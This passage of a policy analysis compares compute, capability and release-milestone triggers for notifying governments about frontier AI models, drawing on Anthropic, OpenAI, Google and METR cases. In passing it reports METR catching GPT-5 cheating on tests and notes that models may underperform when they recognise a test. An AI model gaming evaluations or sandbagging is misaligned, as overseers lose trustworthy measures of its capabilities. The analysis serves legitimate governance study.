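The speed limit stops developers from avoiding the rule by waiting, as employers do with the 90-day rule for layoffs. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer staying under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, and the model would be out of date by then. For 10^26 operations over three years, the limit is about 10^18 operations a second, which roughly 1,000 leading chips can reach at full speed. Many customers with no interest in frontier models rent that much computing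 power, so inspectors would see many false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed run worse.

The procedure has not been tested on data, so it has no accuracy figure. The argument for it is that it must work if three assumptions hold: fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, those companies check who their customers are, and they share records with one another or with an authority. Record sharing is mostly still a proposal. The procedure also examines one customer at a time, so it would miss a training run divided between two sister companies unless the identity checks connected them. It would also miss a developer that trains in its own data centre unless the authority could get the same records there.

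The first step depends on telling training from other work, and researchers have measured how accurately this can be done. Ansari reports that classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model using data from cooperative computing centres, but that accuracy falls when developers spread training over several providers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only the power draw of a single chip. Using 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. They measured power with a probe on the chip, so their result does not show how accurate classification from cloud records would be.

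A classifier that identifies training jobs can be highly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of them training, and the classifier mislabels 3 per cent of each kind. It flags 97 training jobs and 297 others, so about three quarters of its alarms are false.

Both accuracy figures also come from operators who weren't hiding anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence against split runs fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Physics limits how well they can do this, because the step in which a model learns from its errors takes about twice as many operations as the prediction step, and so uses more energy. Seferis and Fist add that a customer can pad a job with fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

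They identify one technique that would defeat their procedure, which is to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Experiments have cut the data that passes between sites by a factor of 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used for the largest part of a model trained this way. If the technique worked for frontier models, a developer could use it to lower the official compute total and to hide the training run from cloud records.

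### No test for clustering below the thresholds

No published study appears to have tested whether training runs bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish their compute, so researchers would have to rely on outside estimates. If those are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4, a run of 9.5 × 10^25 could be estimated at anywhere from 6.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, which would hide a cluster just below the threshold. There are also too few runs for such a test. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26, whereas Kepler and colleagues had nearly 20,000 mergers to study.

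Even good data might show no cluster of models just below the compute threshold. A firm that lowers a merger price to avoid notification ends up just under the merger threshold, but a developer that distils a model may use a tenth of the compute that triggers notification.

### Does compute still pick out the right models?

Policy analysts disagree about whether training-compute thresholds are worth defending. Dean Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), an early criticism, argues that compute is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them one more reason. American banking law also sets duties by size, but banks generally want to grow, which works against the incentive to stay small. AI developers have no such opposing incentive. Within a year of GPT-4's release, Cohere had published a model that beat the original version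 with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

Ball also argues that if the threshold rises with the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it, and if it stays fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models but accepts that governments could keep reporting requirements at the frontier. The objection is therefore weaker against a simple duty to notify than against the duties that follow notification.

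Epoch AI criticizes the total for treating all operations alike. Reasoning training adds more capability per operation than pre-training, and Epoch estimates that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The total also leaves out the tools a developer builds around a model. OpenAI's o3 did markedly better with tools, without extra training.

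Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the same year as Ball's article, describes compute as a crude proxy that should only be used to decide which models to test. The test results should then determine whether any restrictions apply. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler also defended compute as a first filter in 2024, and Heim co-wrote the study for the Commission. Epoch AI itself expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most compute, and accepts that the measure could still identify models that deserve scrutiny.

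Transformer doubts that developers would hide their compute, since a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. That is a reasonable answer to worries about non-compliance, but it doesn't address avoidance, because a company can distil a model or rely on heavier inference without lying to anyone. A compute trigger is therefore most dependable for each developer's largest models and least dependable for cheaper models that catch up with the previous year's frontier. Notice of those cheaper models matters if the authority wants to know when a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

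*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European and American thresholds and Britain's voluntary regime also leave out inference compute. It concludes that compute thresholds are useful for pre-screening but cannot work alone.

The Commission also has to decide whether to move the European threshold. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledge that more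 efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while officials' limited capacity is a reason to raise it.

Raising the threshold would also put more developers close enough to it for the counting rules to matter. At 10^25, the developer that uses 7 × 10^25 on its base run has to notify the Commission however its later training is counted. At 10^26, its duty to notify would depend on how much of the 4 × 10^25 it used afterwards was counted.

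## Triggers based on measured capability

A capability-based trigger requires developers to give notice when a model can do something specified, such as break into well-defended computer networks, regardless of how much compute was used to make it. This prevents most ways of avoiding a compute threshold. For example, a developer that distils a small model from a larger unreleased one would still have to give notice of the small model if it kept the dangerous skill.

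### Why regulators might test for the danger itself

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what policymakers worry about and what they can measure. Compute is easy to measure, but capability is much closer to what worries them. A compute-based trigger requires the developer of a very large model to give notice even if the model is no use to a hacker or a weapons maker, whereas a capability-based trigger would not.

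A capability trigger would also cover small models that are dangerous in one field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities while scoring poorly on general tests. A model trained mostly on virology data with 10^24 FLOP would be a hundred times below the American compute threshold.

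One objection to capability triggers is that tests only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for this reason, and would use them only to adjust a compute threshold over time. A notice duty triggered by hacking ability, for example, gives officials no warning of a model that is dangerous in some other way. Capability notice also tends to come later than compute notice, because before training starts a developer knows how much compute it has reserved but can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

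### The choices behind a test score

Suppose a law required notice of any model that can break into at least 25 of 50 test networks. Somebody would have to pick hacking as the danger, build the networks and set the threshold at 25. The law would also have to specify who runs the test, on which version of the model, and how many attempts and tools the model gets. The US government, under Executive Order 14409, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have answered these questions very differently.

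| Choice | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Advanced cyber skills | Doing or greatly speeding up AI research |
| Tests | Classified | Not fixed in advance |
| Score | Classified | AI progress at twice its normal pace, or AI that could replace all the company's researchers at up to about five times the cost |
| Who decides | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The company |
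| Version tested | Models under development that a developer submits | Released models and the riskiest internal ones, on a date the company picks |
| Effort | Unpublished | The company's judgement |
| What follows | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Stronger safeguards, and outside review if the company redacts its risk report heavily |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers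 AI systems that could carry out sabotage with lasting consequences, which depends on both their skill and how much access people give them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times more efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

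Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version of the company's policy for the same reason. It found that the policy defined a dramatic acceleration in AI research quite precisely but didn't indicate how the company would measure it, and it scored the policy only 25 per cent for quantitative thresholds.

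### Where a developer can gain

The timber firm that felled its trees in two stages had to pay $6,000 to bring the crew back, whereas a developer saves money by testing a model less thoroughly. The cost of restructuring, $R$, can therefore be negative in the inequality $R + pP < N$. The chance of a penalty, $p$, is probably also small, because the authority would have to show that a better test would have produced a higher score.

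Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into each of the 50 networks on any one attempt, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per network it gets into about 10. With three attempts it gets into about 24, one short of the threshold, and with four about 30. A developer that stopped at three could honestly report that its model had failed the test, although a real attacker could keep trying.

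Outside testers have the same difficulty because they see only what the developer shows them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers are useful, but they depend on OpenAI being truthful. METR also caught the model cheating in many cases and had to decide how to score them. If a tester counts cheating as failure, the score may understate what the model could have done without cheating. A model may also perform below its real ability when it recognises a test, though METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5.

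Developers can also test an early version. Under the order, a developer can ask the government about a model still in development, but later training can change the answer. A hacking test of GPT-4o before the extra reasoning training that apparently turned it into o1 would not have measured o1's abilities. A test without the tools that customers will connect also misses what the model can do with them. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that risk increasingly comes from several models working together, which a test of one model doesn't measure.

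A firm also has discretion over how it defines the dangerous ability. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The current version dropped that threshold, and its test for replacing staff requires AI that could do the work of every researcher and engineer. A model could therefore pass the old threshold by a wide margin and still be below the new one. Anthropic suggests in the policy that earlier or easier thresholds may be worth adding. It attributes the wider rewrite to competition, since a developer that paused alone might only give the lead to less careful rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report*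 (August 2026) lists further changes to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons since the previous report.

These changes may all be sensible, but they show that a developer that writes its own threshold can change the threshold instead of the model. If a statute set the threshold, the developer could not change it alone, although it could still argue about what the wording covers.

A company can delay disclosure by testing late, without relying on clever definitions. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start at the determination, even if the model is already in use. A company with this rule could start using a model on 1 March, test it and reach its conclusion on 1 June, and publish on 1 July, four months after first use.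 The EU's compute trigger leaves less room for delay because its two-week period starts once a provider knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

Finally, a developer can treat an unclear result as below the threshold. In the network test, a score of 24 out of 50 has a margin of error of about seven either way, so the model could as easily be well above the threshold as well below it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 addressed this by allowing release with the ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

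This can make a very large difference. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

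| If the threshold were | Notice due, using the lower end (5.3 hours) | Notice due, using the central estimate (12 hours) | Notice due, using the upper end (66 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| 24 hours | No | No | Yes |
| 70 hours | No | No | No |

The upper end is more than twelve times the lower end. METR's November figures show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace a twelvefold increase takes about 13 months. If intervals stayed this wide, a developer that waited for the lower end to pass the threshold would give notice about a year later than one that acted on the upper end, even if both used the same test.

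### A disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR reviewed the part on automated research, with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

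Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of doubled AI progress. In a second amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. But the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

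Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. If a notice duty depended on the capability of each model, Anthropic would not have had to give notice of Mythos 5.2, but if it depended on the company's rate of progress, notice would have been due by 10 November, or as much as four months earlier if METR's suspicion about the July models was correct.

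The evidence probably could not have settled the date. The AI forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A threshold of two falls in the middle of METR's range, so a developer that wanted to stay below it could defend an estimate of 1.5, while a cautious developer could defend 2.5.

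Readers outside the company can do little to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up rival developers, which is a fair reason, though it also suits Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers on both sides uncertain.

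Anthropic had reasons to put off the announcement. Under its policy, crossing the threshold requires costly security projects, and outside review if the company heavily redacts a report. If it also had a clear lead over its rivals, it would have to delay development until it could argue convincingly that it had contained the risk. But a company selling shares can be sued over a misleading prospectus, and some investors may welcome evidence that AI is speeding up its research. Securities law may have prompted the disclosure more than the safety policy did. French firms similarly reported their headcounts more accurately in records that served another purpose.

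### Harder tests for faster models

A fixed score would be hard to write into law, even one based on METR's time horizon, which is one of the best available measures of AI capability. In March 2025 the leading models could do tasks that take people about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

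A score that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold in a year. If a legislature set a threshold at ten times the best current score, the leading developers would pass it in about a year, and many others would follow. A fixed threshold still works for some dangers, since a weapon recipe is no safer once five models can supply it. For other dangers, the right threshold changes over time. Hacking skill that was alarming in January may matter less by December if defenders have used similar models to fix security flaws.

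The test also becomes less informative as models improve. When a model solves nearly every task, its capability is high, but nobody can tell how high. Cotra described METR's suite as nearly saturated in March, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Longer tasks should help, but they cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to measure how long they take, would need 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. A frontier developer can afford that, but a small state agency would have to find the money again each time models outgrew the test.

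Statistical choices also move the scores. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had cut recent models' scores by up to 20 per cent, with smaller effects on earlier models. If a law had used a 25-hour threshold, a model that scored 28 hours before the correction could have scored 22 afterwards with no change to the model itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the scores by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers, the scores could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so METR's data are much better evidence of how fast models are improving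 than of whether one model has passed a particular number of hours, which is what a notice trigger depends on.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature that set a threshold at a multiple of today's score could easily misjudge how much warning it would get.

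All these problems concern tasks with answers a computer can check. Research also depends on judgement, and the evidence on that is thinner. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR's rating for evaluation design had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

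A developer near a threshold could accept its model's high score on checkable tasks but cite these findings as credible evidence that the score overstates what the model can do in practice. An authority would find this argument hard to reject because it will sometimes be correct.

Defining the trigger relative to other models avoids relying on a number that goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year, so the threshold moves as the field does. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a definition tied to time would cover very few systems if scores improved more slowly. A relative threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because a model that was last year's best can still help someone build a weapon.

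### What a secret threshold changes

The cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a developer can't easily aim just below it. By contrast, buyers could price a merger at $49 million because the $50 million notice threshold was public. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail those particular tasks while keeping its other hacking skills.

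Staying under a capability threshold isn't always bad for the public. If a developer leaves hacking material out of the training data and the model really is worse at hacking, it is less dangerous, just as a data centre that accepts a cap on its generators pollutes less. Officials should worry about models that score below the threshold but still have the capability being tested.

Firms that use the system often may work out the threshold anyway. If a developer's own hacking tests give one model 40 points and another 55, and the government tells the developer that it covers only the stronger model, the developer knows the threshold lies roughly between those scores. Further models can narrow that range. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies will also share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The companies that submit the most models, probably the largest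 ones, will learn the most.

The largest companies have another advantage. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed the review framework in August. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. It is unclear whether the companies at the preview also learned the classified score. Even without the score, knowing the procedure would help them plan release dates, while developers that have not seen it have to guess whether a new model might need weeks of government testing.

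That guess matters because coverage can bring restrictions more severe than the order's 30 days of confidential testing. (An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.) In June, before the framework was finished, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which De Mooy says were shut down for nineteen days. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch about twelve days later. A developer that expects this treatment has much more to gain from a low score than one that expects a month of confidential testing.

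Outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats similar models alike, or look for signs of avoidance. Kepler and colleagues could measure the cluster of mergers only because the threshold was public, and researchers cannot look for models just below an unknown score. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

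De Mooy would keep the tests classified and publish the rest. Export controls have long combined public limits, such as the length of encryption keys, with secret methods of assessment. For AI, the government would publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review, the standard of evidence, and a compute or capability screen that lets developers predict whether they will be covered. Publishing the kinds of ability would do little to help developers avoid review, because a developer can't trim a model to stay outside a category as precisely as it can to stay under a number. A public screen would bring back some of the bunching that secrecy prevents. The NSA could also publish each cutoff score after replacing it, with a count of the models that had fallen just short. Researchers could then look for bunching without giving developers a current number to aim under.

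## Triggers based on steps in development and release

A milestone-based trigger requires notice when a developer takes a particular step with a model, such as finishing its training or first giving outsiders access. Confirming that the step has happened doesn't require counting operations or scoring a test, but the step still has to be defined, and the developer can influence which day meets the definition. In the Vanderbilt case, 279 jobs could have ended on either of two dates 60 days apart, depending on the meaning of "termination" in the WARN Act, a term that had seemed just as clear.

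A rule triggered only by a step such as deployment would cover every student who puts a small chatbot online, so legislators also set a threshold. In California, training compute determines which models need a transparency report, and deployment determines when the report is due. A developer that makes it unclear whether it has taken the step usually only delays its obligations.

### Eight steps that could start the clock

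| Step | What notice could still change | How a firm could blur the step |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a large run | Security around the model, and whether the run goes ahead | Approve the run in stages, or call the first stage an experiment |
| End of training | Who tests the model before anyone relies on it | Keep refining the model so that training never clearly ends |
| First internal use | What work the model does inside the company | Call the work testing, or start with one small team |
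| Access for selected partners | Which partners get it, and how soon others follow | Call the partners evaluators |
| Public preview | Safeguards, while the developer still expects to make changes | Call a product that anyone can use "experimental" |
| General release | Restrictions on risky uses, or withdrawal | Leave the model in preview indefinitely |
| Release of weights | Everything beforehand, almost nothing afterwards | Share the weights with "researchers" who pass them on |
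| Major update | Whether anyone tests the changes before customers get them | Divide the update into small ones, or keep the old name |

Earlier notice gives officials more options but less information about the model. When a developer reserves its chips, officials can still ask for better protection against theft, but nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. By general release, officials can read the test results, but customers are about to start building on the model.

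A rule that requires notice "at the end of training" often leaves the due date unclear, because training can have several possible end points. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training on 1 March, a stage of reasoning training on 1 May and safety training on 20 May, then keeps refining the model every month. Notice could be due on any of those three dates, or the developer could argue that it is never due because training has not ended.

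A company that specialises in open-weight models may put a model's weights online on the first day of release, with no partner stage, preview or paid service. A trigger that mentioned only those steps would not cover the release.

### An "experimental" model that anyone could use

In July 2023 Google and other leading developers promised the White House that they would publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, though it described the model as its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent breach of that promise and of similar ones Google had made internationally.

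Tulsee Doshi of Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an "experimental" release, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a second-hand account. The label did little to limit access. Google announced the model on a Tuesday for subscribers who paid $19.99 a month and opened it to all free users of the Gemini app that Saturday, according to 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*.

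On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch, and by then was calling the model a "preview". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the family became generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

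The reply is correct if "public release" in the promise means general release. But then a company could keep a model in preview indefinitely without having to publish a report, however many people used it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, said the delay could mean either that Google had not finished its safety tests, or that it had finished them and now published results only once a model was open to all its users. Google's statement that it tested the model before launch supports the second explanation, which would mean that the report's timing depended only on whether Google labelled the model a preview. In the meantime, outsiders could not judge the risk. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to helping people build biological weapons, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than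 those models.

Google's promise was voluntary, so the late model card broke no law on advance notice. Under SB 53, which came later, calling a model "experimental" would not postpone the report if the model is above the compute threshold, because the law defines deployment as giving third parties access for use. The remaining loophole is the exemption for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer could say that it runs a preview to collect feedback, which is partly true of most previews, but this would be hard to defend for an app open to everyone.

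### A model that OpenAI said was not frontier

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and published a safety report for them.

This makes some sense, because a report on a company's strongest models shows readers roughly the worst that its products can do, and a report on a weaker one adds less. But GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o, and paid graders preferred the websites it built 80 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would consider a model unsafe to release. As Kahn and Nolan noted, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that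 level.

A relative definition of "frontier" also makes the order of releases matter. A developer that plans to launch a stronger model on Wednesday can describe the one it releases on Monday as second best. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the order of its releases for this reason, and it was already selling older reasoning models.

Even the release date was unclear. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that people had been using GPT-4.1 under the code name Quasar for two weeks before the announcement, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The public didn't know whose model Quasar was, but a duty to give notice before public release would have set the deadline before it appeared, two weeks earlier than a duty tied to the announcement.

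### A condition in OpenAI's own safety framework

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution.

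The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. It argued that the framework required extra safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities for any model with high cyber risk, and that OpenAI had not put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026) reports both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

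OpenAI published its report on launch day, so the dispute was about whether the model met a condition, not about missing notice. OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the two conditions in opposite ways. It lacked proof that the model had high cyber capability, but assumed that it did. It also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model fell short. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the framework and found nothing ambiguous in it.

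OpenAI's defence is reasonable in one respect, because it published its interpretation where critics could find it within days. But the same document announced the release, so nobody outside the company had a chance to object first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company only has to follow a plan that it chose and can change, and be honest about it. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

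### When an update becomes a new model

Updates work the same way. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough, so the developer writes the test and is the first to apply it.

Some changes are plainly too small to justify a formal notice. On 22 January 2026, according to its release log, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The weights stayed the same, and an official would have learned nothing useful from being notified.

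Other changes are harder to classify. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November, including Argon, Carbon and Neon. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, one point more than Carbon. It was also cheaper and faster, which probably mattered more to customers. Its gains were uneven. On a test of visual reasoning over documents, it scored 33.4 per cent at one setting, against 28.4 per cent for Carbon, but only 28.0 per cent at a higher effort setting. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon improved substantially on Argon in coding but made up more false answers on a test of factual knowledge. A rule that defined "substantial" by one overall score would miss changes like these.

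Nothing suggests that Google released models quickly to avoid notice, and it gave each one a new name, which makes them easy to treat as new. Names are less reliable in other cases. Google once redirected requests for a dated March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a May version, so even a date in the name did not guarantee which model customers got. In the Gemini app, Neon replaced Argon about five weeks after Argon's launch (Constantin, 2026, *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'*), so users changed models without changing apps.

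A developer that wanted to avoid notice could split a large improvement into small updates. Suppose a law required notice only for substantial updates, defined as those that scored at least five points higher than the previous version, and a developer released ten updates, each one point better than the last. None would require notice, although the tenth would be ten points better than the original. If the law instead compared each update with the last version the developer had reported, the fifth and tenth would require notice. SB 53 has no rule for adding up small modifications.

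Specialised versions raise the same difficulty. Bankston worried that Google's policy of one full report per model family would leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Such a version might score no higher than the original on a general index, and its developer could truthfully call it a variant of a model officials already knew about.

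Frequent releases would strain officials even if every developer reported everything. Google releases roughly one model every two weeks, so a 30-day review of each would leave about two of its models under review at any time. Neon came out eight days after Carbon's general release, so a review that began with that release would have ended about three weeks after Neon replaced Carbon as Google's best model. Officials would have good reason to ask for less notice of minor updates, and developers would then have more to gain by calling an update minor.

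### Months of work before deployment

A company can use a model extensively in-house before any customer has access to it, and the state laws do not count that use as deployment. This gap matters most for models that can speed up AI research, because the developer is their most important user.

Selective access can extend the gap before public release. According to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), an article in the newsletter Binary Breakaway, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, in April 2026. It gave access to large companies but not the public because it considered the cybersecurity threat too great. Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, according to Fortune, so the chosen companies had about two months' head start. The newsletter article also claims, without giving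 a source, that Anthropic could have offered Mythos to the federal government in February. If so, the model existed more than three months before the public could use one like it.

A duty to give notice at general release would not have applied to Mythos until June. Under SB 53's definition, deployment probably began in April, because a company that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software is doing more than evaluating the model. Notice on either date would have come too late to warn officials of Anthropic's earlier internal use.

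Anthropic announced the restriction openly, and no US law then required advance notice of a particular model, so this was not avoidance. Staged release is also a recognised safety practice. If defenders get a hacking tool first, they can repair their systems before attackers get it, and the developer can correct its safeguards while few people depend on them. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders on 28 October and said it would widen access after gathering feedback and improving its guardrails. It announced the general release on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users immediate access to GPT-5.3-Codex but held back full access for other companies' software, which would have allowed automated use at scale. OpenAI also set up a programme for vetted security professionals, according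 to the same report. In 2025 Google took extra time for safety evaluations before widening access to a reasoning mode called Deep Think, according to its *Gemini 2.5*.

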